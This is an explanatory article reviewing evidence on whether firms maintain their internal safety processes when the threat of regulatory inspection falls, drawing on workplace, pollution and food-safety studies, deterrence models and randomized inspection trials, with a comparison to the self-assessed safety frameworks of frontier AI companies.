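# Do firms keep up internal safety processes once regulators stop inspecting? Evidence from workplaces, pollution and food, and what it implies for AI companies

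## Inspections, internal safety processes and AI safety frameworks

In a safety inspection, someone from outside a firm who has a right of access checks what the firm does. Governments inspect factories for dangerous machinery, mills and power stations for pollution, and food plants for contamination. Firms do most of the daily work of preventing harm themselves, through their own audits, hazard checks and tests. They do it because accidents cost money, neighbours and customers complain, some managers care about safety for its own sake, and an inspector may come. Researchers who study regulation have long asked how much of this work would continue if inspections stopped. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, where the leading companies have written their own safety rules and still do most of the checking themselves.

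### What an inspector does

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, and state agencies such as California's Cal/OSHA regulate workplace safety. OSHA says its officers normally arrive without notice, though the employer can insist on a warrant. The officer explains why OSHA picked the site, walks through it with a representative of the employer, talks to some of the workers in private and reads the injury records. If the officer finds a hazard, such as a metal press without a guard, OSHA can issue a citation that names the rule violated, sets a deadline for fixing the hazard and usually proposes a penalty. The employer has 15 working days to contest it. An officer sometimes returns to check that the hazard has been fixed. In July 2025, OSHA announced a settlement that included a $155,000 penalty for a Newark roofing contractor for multiple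 violations (OSHA, 2025).

Pollution inspectors depend more on measurement. A paper mill that pipes waste water into a river under a permit, for example, measures its own discharge and reports the figures. An inspector from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or its state counterpart interviews staff, reads the records behind the figures, photographs equipment and takes samples. The visit may be a walk-through of less than half a day or take weeks, according to EPA's *Monitoring Compliance*. If the mill has broken its permit, the penalty generally includes one part that takes back the money the mill saved by not complying and a "gravity" part that rises with the seriousness of the violation.

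Two agencies do most American food inspection. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps inspectors in slaughterhouses whenever the slaughterhouses are operating and sends inspectors to meat-processing plants every working day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers most other food, and years can pass between its routine visits to a plant. At a cheese factory, an FDA investigator might swab drains and worktops for the bacterium *Listeria*, then give the managers a written list of problems. The agency can follow up with a public warning letter and a second visit. In serious cases, it can suspend the plant's registration, which stops the plant from selling food.

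OSHA worksites, unlike slaughterhouses, are rarely inspected. OSHA has jurisdiction over about 7 million worksites. State and federal inspectors together made 96,956 visits in 2006, according to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), a Berkeley economist's testimony to a committee of Congress. Spread evenly, that is very roughly one visit per site every seventy years. Visits this rare can still influence a firm if it expects an inspection to happen, to find violations and to have consequences.

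### What firms do for themselves

An internal safety process is a routine a firm uses to find and fix dangers in its own operations. A food plant's hazard plan is a clear example. A plant that makes cooked beef patties starts by listing what could go wrong, such as *Salmonella* surviving in the meat. It then identifies cooking as the step where it can control that danger, and sets a temperature that the centre of each patty must reach. A worker measures and records the temperature of every batch. If a batch falls short, the plant cooks it again or throws it away. Someone else checks the thermometer from time to time. The USDA has required such plans of meat and poultry plants since the late 1990s, and a 2011 law extended a similar duty to most food plants under the FDA. Inspectors in these plants now spend part of their time reading the firm's records.

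A self-audit is broader and less regular. A factory's environmental manager or a consultant checks the site against the rules as an inspector would, records any shortfalls and has them corrected. Since 1995 the EPA has rewarded self-audits through its Audit Policy. A firm that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, in most cases within 60, can avoid the entire gravity-based part of the penalty. A firm that finds the violation voluntarily but without a systematic audit can still have that part cut by 75 percent. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

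Regulators encourage such processes partly because they cannot inspect every firm. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the notice that revised the policy, says that government resources are limited, so universal compliance is out of reach unless firms police themselves. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) attributed the spread of self-policing to both new thinking about regulation and a shortage of resources, and added that hardly anyone had evaluated whether the new methods worked. The trend has continued. The U.S. Department of Labor's *How self-audits help build a culture of compliance and trust* (2025) announced an expanded set of self-audit programmes across the department's agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Regulators Roll Out Enhanced Self-Auditing Programs* (2025) reported that these include a larger version of an OSHA scheme in which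 businesses evaluate themselves regularly and avoid routine inspections.

If firms audit themselves because inspectors may come, then self-audits are a poor replacement for inspectors. The EPA's notice cites a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, in which more than 90 percent of the companies that ran audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors did. The survey doesn't show how many would have dropped their audits without that reason. But the Audit Policy itself depends on the threat of enforcement, since a discount on a penalty is worth nothing to a firm that expects no penalty. The legal scholar Douglas Michael argued in *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations* that leaving compliance decisions to firms is feasible only if, among other things, the agency monitors the programme closely and keeps some traditional surveillance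 and direct enforcement in reserve.

A firm that adopts a process does not necessarily carry it out. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, treat adoption as a symbolic act and ask when firms follow through on it in practice. A count of firms with audit programmes does not measure this follow-through.

### Safety frameworks at AI companies

The AI counterpart of the hazard plan is the safety framework, a published policy in which a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models) states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR,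 an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve published frameworks in December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

In these frameworks, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company added protections. One of Anthropic's, in the version METR surveyed, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A safeguard is a protection the company adds in response. Some safeguards stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others limit what users can get the model to do. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on use, but only nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt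 development. Companies also revise their frameworks, and Anthropic substantially rewrote its own in February 2026.

AI safety frameworks are fairly similar to the beef-patty plant's safety process. The threshold corresponds to the temperature limit, the model test to the thermometer, and the safeguard to cooking the batch again. But the plant also has a government inspector who can ask to see the temperature log. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California law now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Even so, Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

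### Specific and general deterrence

An inspection or penalty can change the later conduct of the firm that received it, which is called specific deterrence, and the conduct of firms that did not, which is called general deterrence. For example, if a state fines a paper mill for polluting a river, that mill may discharge less the following year. A second mill that no inspector has visited may hear of the fine and repair its own filters. The distinction follows *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), an evidence review that an economist wrote for the EPA.

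Researchers define "general deterrence" slightly differently, which can mislead readers. Some use it for a firm's response to its own predicted risk of a visit, before any visit takes place. Shimshack calls every response to a firm's own treatment, threatened or actual, "specific", and uses "general" only for effects that spill over from one firm to another. Under either definition, the second mill reacts because the fine has changed its estimate of its own chances of being penalized. A firm that weighs costs will compare the savings from a violation with the penalty and the likelihood of having to pay it. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, judged both kinds of deterrence substantial in American pollution control. A study that follows only inspected firms will therefore miss part of the effect of inspections.

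### Why inspected firms make a poor comparison

Simply comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones is a misleading way to judge whether inspections work, because inspectors do not choose firms at random. OSHA's priorities begin with imminent danger, followed by severe injuries and then workers' complaints. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have higher injury rates than others, which would make inspections appear to cause injuries.

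Comparing the same firm before and after an inspection introduces a different error, because injury rates vary from year to year. A workplace that averages five injuries a year may have ten in a bad year, attract an inspector, and return to five the next year with or without the visit. Levine told Congress that injury rates usually drop soon after a big spike, so if a spike prompted the inspection, a later drop is little evidence that the inspection worked.

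The third error comes from changes in record-keeping. Inspectors often find that a firm's injury log is incomplete and order the firm to keep a better one. Recorded injuries then rise even if real injuries do not. Levine gives the example of very large manufacturing plants, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The first and third errors make inspections look useless or harmful, while the natural fall after a spike makes them look more effective than they are. No single correction will deal with all three.

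Voluntary programmes also have a selection problem. OSHA has reported that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt firms from routine inspections, have injury rates far below their industry average. But firms need a low injury rate to join and to stay in, so, as Levine points out, members would look safer than average even if the programme had no effect.

### How researchers get round the problem

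The cleanest remedy is to choose which firms to inspect by lottery. Inspected and uninspected firms will then on average be alike in everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the inspection. A lottery can work even within a programme aimed at bad firms, because chance still decides which of them are inspected. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial within an OSHA programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate.

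Researchers can seldom assign inspections at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes which firms are inspected for reasons unrelated to how safe they are. A budget cut or an agency's own procedures may do this. From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, used this random selection to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected ones. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which avoids the problem with injury logs.

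Their method of comparison was difference-in-differences, which sets the change in one group against the change in another. Imagine that injuries per hundred workers fall from 10 to 8 at inspected firms and from 9 to 8.5 at the others. Looking only at the inspected firms, one would credit the inspections with a fall of 2. But injuries were falling anyway, and the estimate is

(8 − 10) − (8.5 − 9) = −1.5.

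The calculation assumes that without inspections both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends before the inspections. If inspectors chose their firms because of a recent spike, the assumption fails, and the calculation will count a fall that would have happened anyway as an effect of inspection.

The California study is best read as a strong natural experiment that falls a little short of a clinical trial. Levine called its design the "gold standard", but the U.S. Department of Labor's official review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated its causal evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA selected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some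 discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The reviewers did accept that the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

Some studies report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 80 percent of uninspected plants have a violation, their odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If 60 percent of inspected plants have one, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 4, or about 0.38. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that violations are less common among inspected plants. In this example they are 25 percent less common, not 62 percent less common as the odds ratio might suggest. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages when violations are rare, but they are often not rare.

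### Does it help, does it last, and what if the threat goes?

The California study addresses the most researched question, which is whether an inspection makes the inspected firm safer. How long any improvement lasts is a separate question, and probably depends on what the firm did in response. Some responses are one-off safety investments, such as a guard bolted onto a press, which stays in place once the firm has paid for it. Others are recurring safety efforts, such as measuring the oven temperature, which the plant has to repeat with every batch and can stop doing without anyone noticing.

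The effect of removing the threat of inspection itself is harder to study, and good answers to the other two questions do not settle it. The comparison firms in California were not inspected, but they knew that Cal/OSHA could still come at any time. The study therefore measures what a visit adds for firms that already face that threat. Levine says the method does not capture what the threat does at other workplaces, or the value of rules that firms obey whether or not anyone inspects them.

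Firms might well keep up their safety processes without the threat of inspection. Shimshack's review covers many other influences on pollution, including cheap controls, investors, neighbours and managers' attitudes. One study he cites found that water pollution from Indonesian factories varied strongly with the income and education of people living nearby, even though formal regulation was largely absent at the time. But he reports that every study he reviewed that compared regulation with other influences found regulation more important. Several of those studies surveyed managers who still had a regulator in place, so to learn what managers would do without one, researchers need cases in which the threat of inspection fell for many firms at once, for reasons unrelated to how safe those firms were.

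## How the chance of being caught sets a firm's safety effort

In economists' standard model of how a firm responds when the threat of inspection falls, the firm chooses the level of safety effort that minimizes the sum of its safety costs and expected penalties. *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020) sets out a short version of this model, then tests it on coal-fired power plants during a government shutdown.

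### The expected-penalty model

Let x be the firm's safety effort, such as the hours its staff spend maintaining a filter. More effort raises p(x), the probability that the firm complies with the rules, though each extra hour adds less than the one before. Effort costs the firm g(x). An inspector comes with probability m, and a firm in violation then pays a penalty f. The chance of violation is 1 − p(x), so the firm chooses x to minimise

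(1 − p(x))·m·f + g(x).

The first term is the penalty the firm expects to pay, and the second is the cost of its effort. An extra hour of maintenance is worth paying for if it cuts the expected penalty by more than it costs. The firm therefore adds hours until the two amounts are equal:

m·f·p′(x) = g′(x).

Here p′(x) is the gain in the probability of compliance from slightly more effort, and g′(x) is the cost of that effort. Economists call this equation the first-order condition. When m falls, the left-hand side falls too. The last few hours of maintenance then cost more than they save in expected penalties, so the firm drops them. A lower penalty f has the same effect, because m and f enter only as a product.

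Suppose that p(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and that each unit of effort costs c. The first-order condition becomes m·f·e^(−x) = c. Since e^(−x) is the chance of violation, that chance equals c/(m·f). If m·f is no more than c, the firm makes no effort at all, because even the first bit of effort would cost at least as much as it saved. With a penalty of $1 million and c at $50,000, the results are:

| Chance of inspection in a year | Spending on safety | Chance of violation |
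|---|---|---|
| 50% | about $115,000 | 10% |
| 10% | about $35,000 | 50% |
| 5% | $0 | 100% |

Halving the chance of inspection doubles the chance of violation until the firm's effort reaches zero, after which further cuts in inspection have no effect. So if a regulator stops visiting firms it rarely visited, and their records get no worse, the reason may be that they were already making no effort. Income from fines is also a poor guide to how often firms violate the rules. The firm in this example expects to pay $50,000 a year in penalties in all three rows, because the rise in its violations offsets the fall in the share that inspectors catch.

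The model fits recurring safety effort best, because a firm saves little or nothing by undoing a one-off investment it has already made. Such investments can also make later effort cheaper. In their study of pollution control in Norway, *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) point out that a firm with the right equipment often finds it cheaper to stay within its emission limits. In the example, halving c lowers the chance of violation as much as doubling m.

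The reasoning goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). Becker proposed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

Becker also concluded that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because catching offenders costs public money while raising a fine costs almost nothing. In the example above, a one-in-a-thousand chance of inspection with a $500 million fine would deter the firm as well as a visit every other year with a $1 million fine. Regulators cannot go nearly that far, since laws cap fines and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Within a more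 ordinary range, larger fines may still make up for fewer inspections. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, a survey of environmental managers at facilities under the US Clean Water Act, found that they were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and its likelihood in hypothetical scenarios.

### The puzzle of high compliance

On OSHA's figures, the model predicts very little safety effort. A firm that expected one visit every seventy years, and a penalty as large as the Newark roofer's $155,000, would face an expected penalty of about $2,200 a year, so under the model it should ignore any rule that costs more than that to follow. Yet *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?* (Weil 1996) found that OSHA had large effects on whether businesses complied with specific safety and health standards, despite its "low regulatory profile". Weil's *Assessing OSHA Performance*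 found almost the reverse in construction. Between 1987 and 1993 the construction firms in its sample faced a high chance of inspection every year, but inspections had only a modest effect on their compliance, so the frequency of visits cannot explain both results.

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described a similar puzzle in American pollution control. Inspectors came rarely and regulators seldom fined the violators they found, but most polluters seemed to comply much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

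Harrington's phrase, quoted by Nyborg and Telle, was "thought to be in compliance", and part of the paradox may be that compliance was lower than people thought. In *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), Giles, who ran the EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, estimates that the rate of serious violations is 25 percent or more for most American environmental rules. For many rules with large effects on health, the estimate is 50 to 70 percent or higher among large facilities. For many other rules, Giles says, the agency does not know the rate. Giles blames badly designed rules more than weak enforcement, and contrasts them with the Acid Rain Program for power plants, where compliance exceeds 99 percent.

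Norwegian records roughly fit the standard model once minor violations are separated from serious ones, although they resemble Harrington's paradox when the two are combined. Among the firms that had to report on themselves every year, inspectors visited on average once every 27 months, and they considered prosecution after only about 3 percent of inspections. But Nyborg and Telle found that 79 percent of inspections turned up a violation and 12 percent a major one. The authority normally began with a warning letter and took no further action if the firm corrected the violation. Firms that ignored the letter faced fines, the loss of their permit or prosecution, and nearly all the firms that the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. Minor violations, which carried little penalty, were therefore common, while serious violations that lasted from one inspection to the next were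 rare.

Rare visits can also be more effective than their frequency suggests. Norwegian inspectors focused on equipment, routines and internal audit systems, and could spend several days at a site. An inspector who comes every other year has a good chance of noticing that a firm has no working audit system, though they will almost certainly miss someone who pours chemicals into a river for five minutes a month.

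This evidence comes from one country, Norway, where inspectors visited suspected violators more often, which inflates the violation rate. Still, the paradox needs better evidence. Compliance is only puzzling if it costs more than the expected penalty, and Nyborg and Telle note that reliable figures on firms' compliance costs are hard to find. Some firms probably do more than the fines alone would justify. Economists and sociologists have offered several reasons, which imply very different outcomes if inspections stopped.

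### Closer scrutiny for past violators

Harrington's explanation was that regulators can treat firms differently according to their records. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets out a general form of this scheme, in which the regulator inspects an ordinary group of firms rarely and fines them lightly, but inspects a target group often and fines them heavily. An ordinary firm caught in violation moves to the target group and can leave only after an inspector finds it complying. Complying therefore helps a firm in the target group avoid a likely fine this year and gives it a chance to escape heavier scrutiny in later years.

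Write m₁ and f₁ for the chance of inspection and the fine in the ordinary group, and m₂ and f₂ for those in the target group. Let β be the value the firm puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. If one clean inspection is enough to leave the target group, a firm there will comply as long as its yearly cost of compliance is no more than

m₂·f₂ + β·m₂·(m₂·f₂ − m₁·f₁) / (1 − β·(1 − m₁)).

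The first term is the expected fine, and the second is the value of the chance to escape the target group. Suppose the regulator inspects ordinary firms one year in ten and only warns violators, so f₁ is zero. It inspects target firms every other year and fines violators $100,000, and β is 0.9. The expected fine in the target group is $50,000 a year, but a firm there will pay up to about $168,000 a year to comply. A regulator that treated all firms alike could not get them to pay that much with the same maximum fine, since a firm inspected every year would still face only $100,000 a year in fines.

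The scheme does less to explain high compliance. The firm in this example still violates the rules whenever it is in the ordinary group. It spends an average of ten years there before an inspector catches it, then about two years in the target group, so it complies only about one year in six. A regulator could hold firms in the target group for longer, but this would make escape less likely and so weaken the reason to comply. Friesen shows that targeting offers no advantage if the goal is full compliance, because a firm that always complies has no reason to fear the target group.

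*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result may not hold when firms have different compliance costs and the regulator does not know them. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the two-group scheme in a laboratory and found that participants changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts. Regulators do use something like the scheme, though. When Norwegian inspectors recommended closer attention to a firm, the next visit came about 240 days sooner than it otherwise would have.

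If this is why firms comply, ending inspections would do more damage than the size of the fines would lead you to expect. The firm that was willing to spend $168,000 a year in response to a $50,000 expected fine would have no legal reason to spend anything. Much the same applies to Heyes and Rickman's explanation in *Regulatory dealing*, in which an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, because an agency that no longer inspects has little left to offer firms.

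### Fear of being caught

A firm acts on the risk it believes it faces. If the manager in the first example believes the chance of inspection is 50 percent when it is really 5 percent, the chance of violation will be 10 percent instead of 100 percent.

For *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington and Ohio. Ninety percent of the electroplaters, most of which were small businesses, believed the threat of fines and prison strongly influenced their industry. Sixty percent thought a firm had to comply or close. One owner, who had never been fined, expected inspectors to trace any pollution to the firm easily because no other business in the county used the same chemicals. The researchers concluded that a general sense of steady inspection and enforcement mattered far more to these managers than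 any particular penalty against their own firm or another.

The interviews do not establish whether these managers overestimated the risk. Regulators had made electroplating an enforcement priority, so some of the managers' fear was probably justified. Where compliance does rest on exaggerated fear, it should continue without inspections for as long as the fear lasts. Firms might take years to change their behaviour after a quiet cut in the number of visits, but they could change it quickly if regulators announced that inspections had stopped.

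### Reputation, liability and insurance

An accident can be expensive even if no inspector ever comes. Large chemical companies told Gunningham and colleagues that the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, was a wake-up call for their industry. Chemical companies responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Most of the chemical firms that worried about their reputation did much more than the law required, partly so that the public and their neighbours would keep tolerating them. The small electroplaters faced much less of this pressure, and the interviewers found only three cases where one had made environmental improvements that no regulation required.

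Workers' compensation insurance also gives American employers a financial reason, separate from OSHA, to make workplaces safer, because their premiums reflect injuries at work (Kniesner 1991).

To include such losses in the model, let h be the average amount a violation costs the firm through accidents, lawsuits, premiums and lost customers. The chance of violation in the first example becomes c/(m·f + h). If h is $100,000, ending inspections that used to come one year in ten raises the chance of violation from 25 percent to 50 percent, so effort falls but does not disappear. If h is only $40,000, which is less than c, effort falls to zero. Outside pressure will therefore sustain safety without inspectors only where the firm's own losses are large compared with the cost of preventing them.

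That condition is hard to meet for dangers that rarely cause harm or that outsiders cannot trace. Giles describes how Freedom Industries failed to inspect and repair its corroding tanks until a chemical spill shut down the drinking water of Charleston, West Virginia, for days. Before a spill, this kind of neglect saves money and gives neighbours and insurers little to react to. Inspectors also cause some of the reputational damage, because the public learns from their findings which firms break the rules. In some industries the public has little influence anyway. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) titled their study of trucking *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*.

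### Duty and professional norms

Many managers also say they comply because it is right. Almost half of those Gunningham and colleagues interviewed gave this kind of reason. The people in charge of compliance are often engineers or safety specialists with professional standards of their own. In an earlier study of nursing homes, Braithwaite and Makkai found that, for most homes, compliance had almost no correlation with how likely or severe managers thought punishment would be. If duty is the main motive, safety effort should continue after inspections end.

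Managers have a reason to describe their motives favourably, so interviews probably overstate the role of duty. A sense of duty may also depend on enforcement against other firms. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 firms for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), and 63 percent said they had taken some compliance-related action after learning of penalties against other firms. The researchers think most of these firms already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors could not gain by cheating.

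Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, had a rule of thumb that about 20 percent of people will obey any regulation, about 5 percent will try to evade it, and the rest will obey if they think the 5 percent will get caught. *Building Better Compliance* notes that Bowles had no systematic research behind these numbers. But if many firms do behave like this last group, their standards would hold for a while after inspections ended, then slip as they saw rivals save money by cheating.

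Following professional norms also takes staff and a budget. According to *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026), almost all organisations have adopted compliance programmes in areas with significant enforcement, such as bribery, money laundering, privacy and cybersecurity. Compliance staff may want to keep up the same standards without inspections, but their employers may have less reason to pay for the work.

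## What an inspection changes at the inspected firm, and how long it lasts

The clearest evidence on specific deterrence comes from workplace safety, where regulators have sometimes used lotteries to choose which sites to inspect. Studies of these lotteries found that inspections made dangerous workplaces modestly safer, but researchers disagree about how much safer and for how long.

### Injuries after a random inspection

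In their California study, Levine and colleagues paired each inspected firm with an uninspected one from the same industry and region. If several firms qualified, they chose the one with the closest number of employees. Every firm had a single site and at least 10 workers. According to the Labor Department's review, comparison firms also had to have gone two years without an inspection.

After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent, relative to the comparison firms. The paper's 95 percent confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and about 8 to 40 percent for costs. The inspections very probably helped, but the benefit could have ranged from slight to substantial. The larger fall in costs may mean that firms mainly prevented expensive injuries, but the intervals are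 too wide to be sure.

The researchers also looked for harm to the firms and found none. Employment at inspected firms rose by 2.7 percent relative to the others, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.8 percent, which makes large job losses unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise, ranging from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent. Levine told Congress that 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others.

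A larger federal experiment had a less clear result. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme listed the workplaces that reported the highest injury rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, OSHA's software randomly selected as many as the office could manage. Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, describes results for 13,251 workplaces in these lotteries between 2001 and 2010. Those selected had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the year of the lottery and the next three. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

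The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. OSHA did not inspect about 20 percent of the workplaces it drew, and adjusting for this raises the estimate to 4 percent. It also later inspected many of the workplaces it had not drawn. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection in this programme reduced serious injuries by 9 percent, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

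Much of the gap between 4 and 9 percent probably comes from allowing for the later visits. Johnson and colleagues report that four years after a lottery, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces it selected and 28 percent of those it did not. Because the two groups' inspection rates differed by only 50 percentage points, the 3.5 percent difference in injuries that the researchers found between them implies a reduction of very roughly 7 percent per inspection. The 4 percent figure, however, has the advantage of coming from an analysis the researchers planned in advance.

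Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same programme with a method called regression discontinuity. OSHA put a workplace on its main list if its injury rate passed a cutoff. A workplace just above the cutoff was much more likely to receive an inspection than one just below it, although the two were otherwise very similar. The effect of an inspection is then

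(change in the injury rate at the cutoff) ÷ (change in the chance of inspection at the cutoff).

Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points. Li and Singleton estimate that, in the next calendar year, an inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work or moved them to other duties by about 1.8 per 100 full-time workers, or about a fifth of the usual rate at these workplaces. This implies that the rate of such injuries was about 0.4 per 100 workers lower just above the cutoff than just below it. The total number of recorded injuries did not fall significantly, so inspections may have made some injuries milder without preventing them.

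The estimate also depends on the years in the sample. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* made a similar comparison of 7,045 worksites, covering injuries in the two years before and after 2008. Li and Singleton report that the evaluation found a small, statistically insignificant effect, and that they found much the same when they limited their own sample to the single year of data it used.

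Older studies are even more divided. Levine lists three, published between 1979 and 1991, that found no relation between inspections and injuries. Two compared plants OSHA inspected early in the year with plants it inspected late, on the theory that the early ones had more time to improve. Li and Singleton point out that the early plants also had more accidents to begin with, which would hide a real benefit from inspections.

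Inspections may also have become less effective over time. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff) covered 1979 to 1998. According to a later summary in *Inside the Black Box* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2005), it found that from 1992 to 1998, inspections with penalties had no preventive effect at plants with more than 250 workers but did prevent injuries at smaller plants, especially non-union plants with fewer than 100 workers. The California result fits this pattern, since the average firm in that study had 34 workers.

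### Whether the visit or the penalty does the work

Several studies suggest that inspections improve safety mainly when they end in a fine. Gray and Scholz followed plants for seven years and estimated that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would cut accidents by 1 to 2 percent over three years (cited in Gray and Jones 1990, *Are OSHA Health Inspections Effective*). Mendeloff and Gray cite other work by Gray and Scholz as evidence that the effect of OSHA inspections comes mainly from those that impose penalties. Haviland and colleagues found larger safety gains after larger fines (cited in Watson 2025, *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*).

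These findings do not prove that the fine itself makes the difference, because inspectors fine firms where they have found something wrong, and those firms have more to fix. Mendeloff and Gray got very similar results when their analysis used whether the inspector cited a serious violation instead of whether the inspector imposed a penalty. To separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the discovery, a regulator would have to waive fines at random among firms with the same violations.

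The lotteries can't separate the effect of a visit from the effect of a fine, because they assigned only the visits, and fines depended on what inspectors found. In Li and Singleton's data, about two-thirds of the extra inspections at the cutoff led to a penalty, and the average penalty per inspection was about $6,000. The lottery results therefore describe visits that carry a good chance of a modest fine, and are a poor guide to visits by someone who has no power to issue one.

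Mendeloff and Gray tried to find out what firms do after a penalty by looking at which injuries fell. If a firm corrects only what the inspector cited, a citation for an unguarded machine should reduce only injuries from hands getting caught in machines. If the firm tries harder to comply with all of OSHA's rules, every kind of injury those rules cover should become rarer. If the inspection shocks managers into paying more attention to safety in general, even injuries that no rule covers should fall.

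At plants with fewer than 250 workers, the largest effect was on exertion injuries, such as strains from lifting, which OSHA's standards do not address. This suggests that inspections made managers pay more attention to safety in general. Firms also fixed particular hazards, since citations for missing protective equipment reduced the injuries that such equipment prevents.

Firms are more likely to keep these changes if the changes pay for themselves. Workers' compensation costs at the California firms averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26 percent cut is worth about $6,600 a year. Levine adds indirect costs such as lost production and estimates a total saving of $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection over five years. The indirect costs are based on a survey of business executives' estimates, and the total doesn't subtract what the firms spent on safety. Even so, some firms had probably been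 missing improvements that would have saved more than they cost.

Watson provides some support for this idea by comparing plants that were liable for a fine after a surprise inspection with very similar inspected plants that were not. At plants with fines below $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5 percent relative to unfined plants, and the chance of closure roughly halved. At plants with larger fines, employment fell by about 1 percent and the chance of closure rose by 70 percent. Watson's explanation is that small fines tend to go with hazards that are cheap to fix, and that some managers had not realised the fix would save them money. For example, lead dust on work clothes often needs only proper laundering, while protecting workers from the solvent methylene chloride takes expensive air filters and monitoring.

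If this is right, an inspection can lead to some improvements that save the firm money and others that cost it money. A manager who discovers that laundering clothes saves money has no reason to stop when inspections end, but one who runs costly air filters only because of a citation can save money by turning them off for as long as nobody checks.

### How long the improvement lasts

The injury studies differ on how long the benefit lasts. Levine told Congress there was evidence that the improvement in California lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Li and Singleton found a benefit only in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle. The effect had disappeared in each of the next two years, and they suggested that it may be "ephemeral".

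But their later estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with a lasting benefit. By then, regulators may also have inspected some of the workplaces just below the cutoff, which would shrink the difference. The federal lottery does not resolve the disagreement because its headline results are averages over four or five years, and a large early benefit that faded could produce the same average as a smaller benefit that held steady.

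Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance with the US Occupational Safety*, analysed 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants from 1972 to 2006. Inspectors cited 28 to 48 percent fewer violations on their second visit to a plant than on their first. The number fell much more slowly on later visits. Inspectors found more violations the longer a plant had gone without a visit, but the increase was only about 15 percent over five years.

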